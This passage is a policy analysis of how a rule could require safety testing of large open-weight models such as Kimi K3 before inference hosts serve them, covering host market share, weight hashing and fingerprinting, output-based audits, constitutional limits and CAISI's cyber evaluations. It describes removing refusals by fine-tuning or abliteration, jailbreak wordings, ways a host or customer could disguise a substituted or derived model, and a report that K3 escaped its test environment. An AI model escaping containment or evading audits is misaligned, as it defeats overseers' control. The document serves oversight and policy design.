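The case for regulating hosts depends on most people using the largest open models through them. This is likely for K3, but the evidence consists of judgements rather than measurements. Analysts told Reuters that few customers would run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on their own infrastructure. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* cites a similar New York Times forecast that most users would go to Moonshot or a licensed company. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* calls self-hosting impractical for most engineering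 teams, but Fireworks earns money when customers believe this.

The hardware costs support the forecast for individuals and small firms, but count against it for a company with steady demand, which might run K3 on its own server for a third of Moonshot's price. Such companies also use the most tokens, so most K3 users could rely on hosts while a large share of its tokens come from private servers.

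Private use is hard to count because people can run a downloaded model without reporting it to anyone. Download figures are a poor substitute, since one download may serve thousands of people or none. National Law Review reports more than a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, which also form the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Many Qwen models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the claim that most use goes through hosts is much weaker for open models in general than for K3.

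Even for K3, some hosted use does not go through American hosts. Moonshot runs its own service and has been trying to expand it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a CNBC report that the company was in talks to rent at least 8,000 accelerators in Europe, mainly for inference. A duty on American hosts would not affect customers of Moonshot's own service.

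The best-known figure on market share comes from a router. National Law Review puts Chinese models at roughly 61% of the tokens that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026. This says less about hosted open models than it may seem to, for several reasons:

- It covers only traffic through OpenRouter. A company that buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Together AI or Bedrock does not appear in it, and neither does one that runs a model itself.
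- It sorts models by country and not by whether their weights are open. American open models fall outside the 61%, while any closed Chinese models fall inside it.
- It counts tokens, so a few agents that work for hours can outweigh thousands of people who ask short questions. Cheap models probably attract more of this heavy work.
- The article appeared before Moonshot published K3's weights, so the figure cannot include K3 on any other company's servers.

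OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes it easy to compare and switch models, and they may be more sensitive to price than other buyers. Chinese models could have a high share on OpenRouter but a low share overall. If OpenRouter carried 5% of all tokens, for example, and Chinese models had 10% of the rest, their total share would be about 13%.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* attributes 30 to 46% of companies' token use on Chinese open-weight models to US businesses that go through services like OpenRouter, citing only "recent data". If the figure is correct, American companies are a large group of customers for these models, but this figure also doesn't measure use on private servers.

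### Whether there are few hosts

AIgazine's *Kimi K2.5 now live on 8 API providers* counted eight companies that offered K3's predecessor over the internet. K3 has at least eight hosts: Moonshot, Alibaba Cloud, Amazon, Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Together AI and Umans. The true number is probably higher, since Reuters' sources mentioned unnamed smaller platforms and published lists can miss hosts. For example, DeepInfra notes that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and their hosts, did not list DeepInfra as a K3 provider.

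A regulator could easily write to eight companies, or even thirty, but the number of hosts does not measure how concentrated the market is. If eight hosts had equal shares, the largest three would carry 38% of the traffic. In the spam study by Levchenko and colleagues, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. A regulator would need each host's token count to tell where K3 falls between these cases.

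The number of hosts can also grow quickly because the inference software is public and new hosts can rent suitable accelerators. Even a company as small as Umans was ready on the first day.

Inference providers therefore only partly meet the first condition for a chokepoint. Few companies host K3 today compared with the thousands that host websites, but only the supply of chips stops others from joining them.

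### What it costs to do without a host

A customer who loses access to K3 at one host can switch to another, rent machines to run the model, or buy the hardware. These options differ greatly in cost.

Customers can easily switch hosts. Fireworks' service on Foundry and DeepInfra's service both accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer switching between them may only have to change the address, the account key and the model's name. A customer who uses a router may not have to do anything. Spammers, by contrast, found it slow and costly to replace a bank.

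Hosts are not perfectly interchangeable. In AIgazine's comparison for Kimi K2.5, the first token of the final answer arrived after 6.5 seconds at Baseten and 39.4 seconds at Novita AI. A large company may also want a contract through Microsoft or Amazon, with the controls that its other software already uses. Being left with an obscure host would be a loss for such a company, but a half-minute wait is only a minor nuisance to someone who wants an untested model for a harmful purpose.

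Renting or buying machines is a realistic alternative for a company with steady demand, but the hardware costs in the previous section make it a poor one for an individual who asks a few questions a day.

Avoiding hosts altogether is therefore expensive for small and irregular users, so the second condition holds for them. It does not hold for large companies, and it does not hold for any customer if the rule applies to only some hosts.

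Moonshot's $20 million threshold is a poor model for a testing rule. Moonshot loses little by ignoring small hosts, because they have little revenue to share. But a host that earned just under $20 million and spent half of it on hardware could run about 60 servers with eight B300 GPUs each. LMSYS's standard settings allow about 100 simultaneous requests per server, so this host could handle about 6,000 requests at once. If a testing rule exempted it, customers of larger hosts could switch to it in minutes.

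## What a host can know about the model it runs

A host can follow a testing rule only if it can tell which models have passed the tests. This is easy when the host installed the model and much harder when a customer did.

The host of a shared endpoint picked the model, so it knows exactly what it serves, including any compression or further training. Companies that resell the service know less. OpenRouter, for example, has to trust the host about which model is answering unless it tests the answers.

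On a dedicated endpoint, the customer may supply the weights, but the host stores the files and loads them with its own software, so it can compare them with files it already knows. When a customer rents only the machines, the customer installs everything, and the owner normally doesn't look at the files.

### Recognising an exact copy

People usually compare large files by cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's entire contents. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Every part of the file affects the result, so changing a single bit changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

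A regulator could publish the hashes of the models that passed its tests, and hosts could check their copies against the list. At 1 GB per second, hashing K3's 1.56 TB of weights would take about 26 minutes.

Hashes work well for enforcing a list of approved models but badly for enforcing a list of banned ones, because changing a single weight changes the hash. If a customer alters a model that failed testing, a host that serves only approved files will still reject it, but a host that blocks only banned files will accept it.

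An approved list, by contrast, can exclude harmless variants of a tested model, because any change to the weights file alters its hash. Storing the weights in another format or at lower precision changes the hash even if the model's answers stay almost the same. A matching hash also verifies only the weights, so the host's filters and settings can still make the served system behave differently from the one the regulator tested.

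### Recognising a derivative model

For a model as large as K3, the simplest clue to its origin is its architecture. To run a model, inference software needs the number of layers and the number of experts in each layer. If a customer uploads a model with 93 layers and 896 routed experts in nearly every layer, it is almost certainly K3 or a derivative, because very few organisations could afford to train another model with that architecture. Amazon already checks the architecture of uploaded models.

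However, the shape does not distinguish the original K3 from a copy without its safeguards. It also does not reliably identify a model after someone has cut parts out of it or built its weights into a larger model.

To detect these changes, a host can compare the weights themselves. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether two sets of weights are related. Related models include those made by fine-tuning, further training on up to trillions of tokens, removing parts (pruning), and using a small model's weights as the starting point for a larger one (upcycling).

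Most methods reduce each model to a "fingerprint", a set of numbers that should survive such changes, and compare the fingerprints. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) lists methods that use statistics from each layer or from the attention weights, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. *modelDNA* (2026) uses only a sample of the weights, which would save time on a model of K3's size. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues, which summarise how a table of weights transforms its input. Reordering the table's rows and columns would defeat a number-by-number comparison but leaves the singular values unchanged. In experiments that included two 7-billion-parameter models, SELF still matched related models after quantization, pruning and fine-tuning.

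Some fingerprints are less durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several on altered models, using similarity scores where identical models get 1. Fine-tuning clearly lowered the scores of two weight-based methods on some models. After pruning, one of these methods showed almost no similarity, and the other's scores were all below 0.58.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's pattern of internal activity when it refuses harmful requests to identify the model. This fingerprint survived quantization, fine-tuning and merging, but it was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. A regulator would be especially concerned about models altered this way.

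A fingerprint match can also have serious consequences for the company accused of copying. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleges that Huawei built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, based on an average correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights. Under a testing rule, a false match could lead a host to turn away a legitimate model.

#### Testing descent without the weights

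*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether one model was derived from another. The test uses only the models' answers, so a router or regulator could run it too. The researchers send the suspected derivative and its supposed parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and count how often both models produce the same token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so they repeat the comparison with several control models. They conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any of the controls.

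Among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 5–10% of those the test flagged were not derivatives (90–95% precision), and it missed 10–20% of the actual derivatives (80–90% recall). The share of false alarms would differ on a host's own mix of uploads.

These results may not carry over to frontier-scale models. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, and K3 has 700 times as many. The more recent *Stemma* (2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, and they warn that heavy fine-tuning or deliberate disguise could defeat the test. Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) that comparisons using random or hand-written prompts are not robust to changes made after release. Their method searches for prompts that bring out token preferences a base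 model shares with its derivatives.

Even a perfect test of descent would only link a derivative to a parent whose test results are known. It would not show whether the derivative itself is dangerous, so the rule would have to specify when a derivative needs its own tests.

### What the owner of rented machines can see

On bare rental, the owner of the machines collects a great deal of data, but almost none of it concerns the model. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six of them. They sorted the data into five kinds:

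| Data | Examples | Already collected? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Who is renting |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done, and a hint of its purpose |
| Data centre | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Type of work and amount of computing |
| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | By some providers | The same, in more detail |
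| Customer's files | Code, weights, training data | No | Which model is running |

A provider can tell what type of work is running from hardware use and network traffic. A large training run keeps its accelerators steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside world. The provider could set thresholds for such patterns by hand or train a classifier to recognise them.

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer does by multiplying the chips' top speed by the hours rented and an assumed rate of use. It can get a closer estimate by reading the counters built into the chips. Both methods give only an upper limit for any one job, because a customer may run several.

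Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt that a commercial provider would do as well, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

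The problem is worse when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 10,000 customers are breaking a rule, and that a classifier misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag 95 customers who are breaking the rule and 495 who are not.

Such a classifier could not enforce a testing rule anyway, because K3 and a copy of K3 without its safeguards use the hardware in almost the same way. A host can see from billing records that a customer rented enough memory to run K3, but customers rent such servers for many other purposes.

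Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are running and checking the declaration against the data. This could expose a customer who declares inference but trains a large model, but not one who declares a different model of the same size.

Confidential computing might eventually close this gap. Many recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software loaded there. If that statement included a hash of the weights, a customer could prove that it was running an approved model without showing anyone its files. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. Without attestation, confidential computing widens the gap by hiding the customer's files more thoroughly from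 the machine's owner.

### Which tools are ready

In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI inference and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use. Ansari based the ratings on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon Bedrock. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and gave five the same rating as Ansari.

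Hosts can already do several things that would help them carry out a testing rule. They can count the tokens in each request, identify the account that sent it, restrict a model to certain customers and suspend a running service. Some companies also publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but no independent party has to confirm them.

But the tools that could prove to an outsider which model produced an answer are among the five that are not ready. Ansari expects attestation from sealed hardware to take two to three years, because the technology exists but the hosted services he studied do not offer it. He expects mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and hardware certificates attached to every output, to take roughly five to ten years.

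A "currently deployable" rating means only that a company sells the underlying technology. Ansari separately assessed how well each tool would hold up against different adversaries, and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer (a company or agency that runs the model with a government's resources). He also found that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model while leaving those on the host's platform in place.

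The state-level result matters less for an ordinary American host, whose staff and assets a court can reach, than for a foreign service whose government wants it to ignore the rule. A more immediate limitation is that the ratings cover only major commercial providers, so they don't show what specialist hosts such as Baseten or Umans can do. Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage.

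### Checking a host from outside

A host that knows which model it serves may still misreport it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a commercial version of this problem, in which a host advertises one model but serves another, such as a smaller one from the same family. A useful check must detect the switch without flagging honest hosts, even when a dishonest host tries to evade it.

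*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical check for open-weight models. An auditor runs the published weights on a trusted machine, sends the same prompts to the host and compares the two sets of answers. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so even identical models give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor therefore has to check whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

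It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. The auditor then calculates:

distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the host's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose that two answers from the trusted machine match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host. If an answer from one set also matches an answer from the other in 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, which shows no difference. If answers from different sets match in only 9 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether chance could produce a distance that large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

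Gao and colleagues simulated the test with 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and at most 50 tokens per answer. The test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked version of a model. It detected fine-tuned versions more than half the time, even after one short round of training. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test always detected the change, except between models in the Llama family, where the detection rate could fall to about 75%.

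They then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, only one or two would be expected to differ by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but an auditor of K3 would also need a large server to produce the trusted answers.

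The eleven hosts were not necessarily cheating, since compression, a watermark or a faulty setting can all change a model's answers. Some of the endpoints differed from the published weights more than an entirely different model would have. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises this test and similar ones because they compare a service with a single reference set-up, which makes an honest host's change of settings look like a switch of models. Methods that look for the closest known model have the opposite problem, because an unauthorised derivative of K3 would probably be closest to K3 and pass as the original.

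A host determined to hide a model substitution is harder to catch. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outsiders usually see only the customer's interface and cannot inspect the host's logs or control how it generates answers. Checks that rely on output alone are therefore often not very robust against realistic ways of substituting a model.

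#### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* publicly compared services running the company's Kimi K2 model, because users who chose a host for price or speed could overlook differences in accuracy. It focused on tool calls, which are structured requests a model makes for another program to do something, such as run a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the software sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares when and how the model calls tools there and on Moonshot's own service.

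In the 15 November 2025 comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster Turbo service made 1,984. Fireworks made 1,703, about 13% fewer than the standard service. Every call from all three had the correct format. Fireworks' model was therefore less likely to call tools, but the counts are not enough to determine whether its weights, software or settings were responsible.

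Software was the cause in another case. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's Kimi K2 results on vLLM. The outcome depended on the version of the chat template, a small file that puts a conversation into the format the model requires, so a host could have the right weights and still score badly.

Moonshot later released a broader checking tool alongside Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it helps users check whether a host runs the model accurately. It includes ordinary benchmarks in mathematics and image understanding, with Moonshot's own scores for comparison. These checks measure quality, so a derivative model without safeguards could pass if it still did mathematics and called tools correctly.

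A regulator could also require a host to submit the hashes of its installed files and keep records of changes, and could send inspectors if the answers looked wrong. It could then use statistical tests to choose which hosts to inspect. The regulator should buy access as an ordinary customer, as the researchers on email spam did, because a host that recognised the regulator's account could treat it differently.

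### Customers' privacy and the US Constitution

Enforcing a testing rule does not require reading users' conversations, because the rule applies to the model. But on dedicated endpoints and rented machines, the weights may belong to the customer, so checking them may mean inspecting the customer's data. Lisa Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines how far the US government could go in making cloud companies inspect customers' data. The article is about oversight of AI training, but much of its analysis also applies to uploaded models.

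The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and generally does not cover searches that a company makes for its own reasons. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court allowed Google to search customers' files for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing hashes. The court treated Google as a private party partly because no law required it to make the comparison. That reason would no longer apply if a law required hosts to hash every uploaded model. A host might then count as a government agent, and its checks could require a warrant or another legal justification.

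The customer would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy in the files. Lu argues that encryption supports that expectation, as a lock on a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and compares encryption to translating a text, which has never given the text constitutional protection. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

The Fourth Amendment gives less protection to information that customers must give a company for its ordinary business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the telephone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland*. Lu concludes that records of computing use would probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment as well, while encrypted content would stay protected. Records of computing use are therefore the easiest to obtain legally, but they cannot identify a model.

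A host could use its terms of service to get customers' consent to a check, but courts disagree about whether such consent is enough. One court accepted Microsoft's terms as consent to scan files in its cloud storage. Another held that an email provider's right to access messages did not end its customer's expectation of privacy. Consent would be more convincing if the host stated plainly in its terms that it compares uploaded weights with a government list and reports the result.

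The First Amendment could protect cloud companies, since it limits the government's power to make them speak. Lu expects courts to allow requirements to report plain facts, such as how much computing a customer used. Courts might be stricter if a company had to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes. A testing rule would therefore be legally safer if the host reported only facts, such as the model's name and hash, and an independent laboratory judged the danger.

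The most vulnerable requirement would be an order to build a way around customers' encryption. Lu argues that this would force companies to write software that contradicts their own privacy promises. The same dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved it. A back door affecting every customer would be harder to justify than access to one phone, and malicious customers could still add their own encryption.

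### Where a regulator could check compliance

These objections are weakest for shared endpoints, where the host chose the weights and reports on its own product. A regulator could compare the hashes of the installed files with an approved list and test the service as a customer. This would not catch every dishonest host, but a false report would leave evidence in files and records that an inspector could demand.

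On dedicated endpoints, a host can reliably recognise exact copies of approved models. It can usually identify an ordinary derivative of a very large model from its shape, but published methods are not accurate enough to settle every disputed case. The rule would work best if customers had to declare the parent model and agree to a comparison before uploading their weights.

A provider that rents out bare hardware can identify the customer and record how much computing they used, but cannot confirm which model they run. Until attestation becomes a normal part of renting accelerators, a testing duty for these rentals would depend on the customer's own declaration, with penalties if an investigation later proved it false.

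## How a rule requiring tests before hosting would work

Once hosts can identify the models they serve, a testing rule has to specify which models it covers, who tests them, what the tests measure and what happens if a model fails. It also needs a procedure for withdrawing approval.

For open-weight models, requiring tests before hosting is weaker than requiring them before release. The weights may already be public when a host applies for approval, so the rule can only control when and on what conditions hosts may start selling access.

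### Which models to cover

Lawmakers could define the covered models by their number of parameters, by the computing used to train them or by their measured abilities.

A parameter count is the easiest threshold to apply, because a host can read it from the model's files, but it does not reliably indicate how capable a model is. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 has about 0.7 trillion, but according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. A threshold of one trillion parameters would cover DeepSeek V4 Pro and miss GLM-5.2.

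A rule could set its threshold by training compute, as the 2023 executive order did at 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so by this estimate it would reach the threshold after about 160 trillion tokens. But Nvidia's model catalogue lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed, so a host could not tell whether K3 reaches the threshold.

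Measured ability is closest to what the rule is meant to control. CAISI already condenses many test results into one score per model, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

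A regulator could set the threshold as a score on such a scale, but would then have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A size limit followed by a short screening test would reduce this problem. For example, the regulator could give the short test to every open-weight model above 500 billion parameters (an illustrative figure), and the full test only to those that scored above a set level. It could also require testing for a smaller model with unusually strong public results.

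The threshold could be fixed or move with the best closed models. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed in cyber tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Moonshot applies a moving standard to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 that it announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to publish weights that exceed the best existing cyber abilities. Under this standard, developers could release a more dangerous open model every time a closed laboratory advances those abilities. A fixed limit would avoid this, but the regulator would have to revise it as defences improve.

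### Who could run the tests

The developer knows the model best, but a foreign developer has no duty to take part in testing, and any developer has an interest in the result. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Part of the difference came from tests with unpublished questions. On one such software test, PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public science test, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. A developer has a reason to aim for high scores to attract customers but would want low scores on a test of dangerous abilities, so the regulator should keep some questions secret in both kinds of test.

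A host already has the hardware and could start testing a model as soon as it has the weights. But it would be judging a product it wants to sell, and ten hosts offering the same model would repeat the same tests.

A government institute has no such commercial interest, but it may lack money or be slow to publish. CAISI's results on DeepSeek-R1, for example, went unpublished. The former State Department official who wrote about them for Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust capacity, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

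Accredited auditors would add testing capacity, and private testers already evaluate open models. In a comparison by a Nikkei publication and the American company Weights & Biases, Kimi K3 came sixth overall but 70th at recognising inappropriate content, according to 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*, a Taiwanese news report. The regulator should assign auditors to hosts, because hosts that paid auditors directly could choose the most lenient one.

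### CAISI's evaluations of open models

CAISI's work in 2026 shows that a government can test large open models without the developer's help.

| Model | Timing | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested in April, published 1 May | Nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | Released 16 June, report dated 8 July | General and cyber abilities, safeguards, resistance to hijacking | Cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February |
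| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Service opened 16 July, results published 23 July | Two cyber tests | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |

To evaluate GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a version compressed to 8 bits, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check the set-up, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks and reproduced the company's results. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the same way, using one published benchmark to check the set-up. CAISI didn't need the developer's permission for either evaluation.

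The GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after the model's release, but it includes a stock market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished this version at least 31 days after release. CAISI (2025) also quickly evaluated an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it.

The Kimi K3 assessment was faster still, but narrower. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published the results four days before the weights' release, so the testers must have reached the model through a hosted service. They say that how the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

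One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and scores points for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

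In the other test, called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The joint assessment concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder, since the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

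These evaluations support a rule on cyber risk better than one that also covers biological weapons and loss of human control. CAISI measured which sensitive biological questions GLM-5.2 would answer and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. A test of dangerous ability would have to measure how much the answers help someone without expertise.

None of the three evaluations tested whether a model tries to escape human control. Such a test could place the model in a sealed environment and record whether it gets around network limits, copies itself or hides what it is doing. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who found that K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's site.

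Just Security's contributor would also test models for hidden back doors and alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI has published tests of political alignment, but a regulator that refused approval because of them would be judging the political content of a model's answers as well as its dangers. A test that left out political alignment would be easier to apply equally to American and Chinese models.

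### Testing safeguards that users can remove

The main technical objection is that a model could pass a test of its safeguards and be made dangerous within an hour. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test can measure how often they do. But someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or use abliteration, which removes the internal signal that leads to refusals. MacCarthy accepts that this sometimes takes only minutes. He describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

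MacCarthy replies that people can also get around closed models' safeguards by fine-tuning those models or training another model on their answers. He thinks the chance that someone will remove a safeguard is no reason to leave it out.

This reply justifies building safeguards into open models, but it does not justify testing those safeguards, because once a model is downloaded, nobody can reject a fine-tuning job or close a user's account. A good refusal score is therefore weak evidence of what a determined user could do with the weights.

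A host can run a classifier, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It can also monitor accounts for a series of requests that look harmless one at a time, and verify a customer's identity before allowing work on cyberattacks. Customers of a shared endpoint cannot alter the weights or switch off the filters, so a regulator can test the model together with these safeguards and require the host to keep using the version that passed.

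A host's filters cover only hosted use, so someone who downloads K3 and removes its refusals avoids the filters as well. Customers of the host also lose some privacy, because the filters have to process their conversations.

### Separate tests for the weights and the service

The rule needs two tests, because the weights and the served system can give very different results.

| | Test of the weights | Test of the served system |
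|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What the model can do for someone who has removed its refusals | How much of this a host's customer can obtain |
| How testers run it | On their own machines, with refusals removed | Through an ordinary account with the host |
| How often | Once for each model | Once for each host's service |
| When to repeat it | After substantial further training | After changes to the model, filters or customer checks |

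CAISI already tests ability and safeguards separately. For its GLM-5.2 report, it measured the American models' abilities with their developers' filters switched off, and tested their safeguards with the filters on. GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either case, because someone running it privately would have none. CAISI warns that tests through a hosted service could give different results, especially for safeguards.

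A test of the weights would have to go further than CAISI did. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place, so its ability scores could be too low wherever a model refused to try. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, because in a separate safeguards test on ten of the tasks, the model never refused to develop an attack. Leaving refusals in place could matter much more in biology, where models refuse more often.

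The same report shows why a test of the service should include long tasks. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings designed to defeat refusals). The model refused most of them both times, but it helped with attacks on V8 when the task contained no sign of malice. A test that used only direct requests would therefore have overrated the model's safeguards. To score long tasks, CAISI counts how many messages a model completes, up to 300, before it refuses or a filter stops it.

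### When an altered model needs a new test

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why approval of K3 should not cover every model derived from it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers train a finished base model on particular kinds of task. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cyber test, compared with 33 for its predecessor.

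Moonshot had removed cyber-related material from the training data. A similar version trained with that material scored 90.5, according to The Indian Express, which notes that nobody had independently verified the figures. Colville reports that Moonshot said better general programming data had also improved the model's hacking ability. Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro had the strongest cyber results of any open model in its own tests and refused no questions on safety grounds.

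To compare the old and new versions of a model, a regulator would need to test both in the same way. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights in November, lists an ExploitBench score of 74.7 for K3.1 Pro. CAISI's figure for K3 was 32%, but differences between the test set-ups may explain some of the gap. CAISI itself published two scores for GLM-5.2, 21% in its own report and 24% in the joint assessment.

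Most derivatives involve far less training. Fine-tuning K3 on a law firm's contracts is unlikely to make it much better at hacking, but may weaken its refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that even harmless fine-tuning can do this and that standard evaluations often miss the change. A small fine-tune therefore needs a new check of its safeguards, though probably not of its abilities.

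The test required for a derivative model could depend on how much extra training it received. A host that lets customers train derivatives on its machines, as Together AI does, already knows how many accelerator-hours each job used. The rule could require a full test above some threshold, such as 10,000 accelerator-hours, and an automated safeguards check below it. Customers could avoid the full test by splitting a large job into smaller ones, unless the host added up all the training since the last test.

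If a customer trained a derivative elsewhere, the host could confirm the parent model by comparing the weights, but could not tell how much training the customer had done. If the customer could not document the training, the host should treat the derivative as a new model.

Compression normally makes a model slightly worse, so approval of the original could cover a compressed copy. CAISI's check on GLM-5.2 suggests a suitable procedure. The host would run a few benchmarks to confirm that the copy performs as expected, then repeat the safeguards check.

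### What a failed test would mean

The rule could attach different consequences to different results:

- No host may serve the model. This suits an ability with little legitimate use, such as detailed help with making a pathogen, if the hosts' filters fail to block it.
- Hosts may serve the model only to verified customers. Security companies could then use its hacking abilities to test their own systems. When a router sells the access, it would have to do the checks, because the host may not know who the user is.
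- Hosts must add safeguards and pass another test of the service before they sell to the public.

MacCarthy favours banning models that fail, but a ban based on ability alone would be difficult to apply fairly. Four closed models already on public sale had completed The Last Ones before K3 did, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. These tests used versions without the developers' outer filters. If a single success triggered a ban, the rule would remove several American models that are better at hacking than K3.

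A fairer rule would use the test of the weights to decide how much protection a model needs, and the test of the service to check whether a host provides it. A host could keep offering K3 if its filters and customer checks were good enough. The rule would ban a model when no tested set of safeguards kept the danger within the limit.

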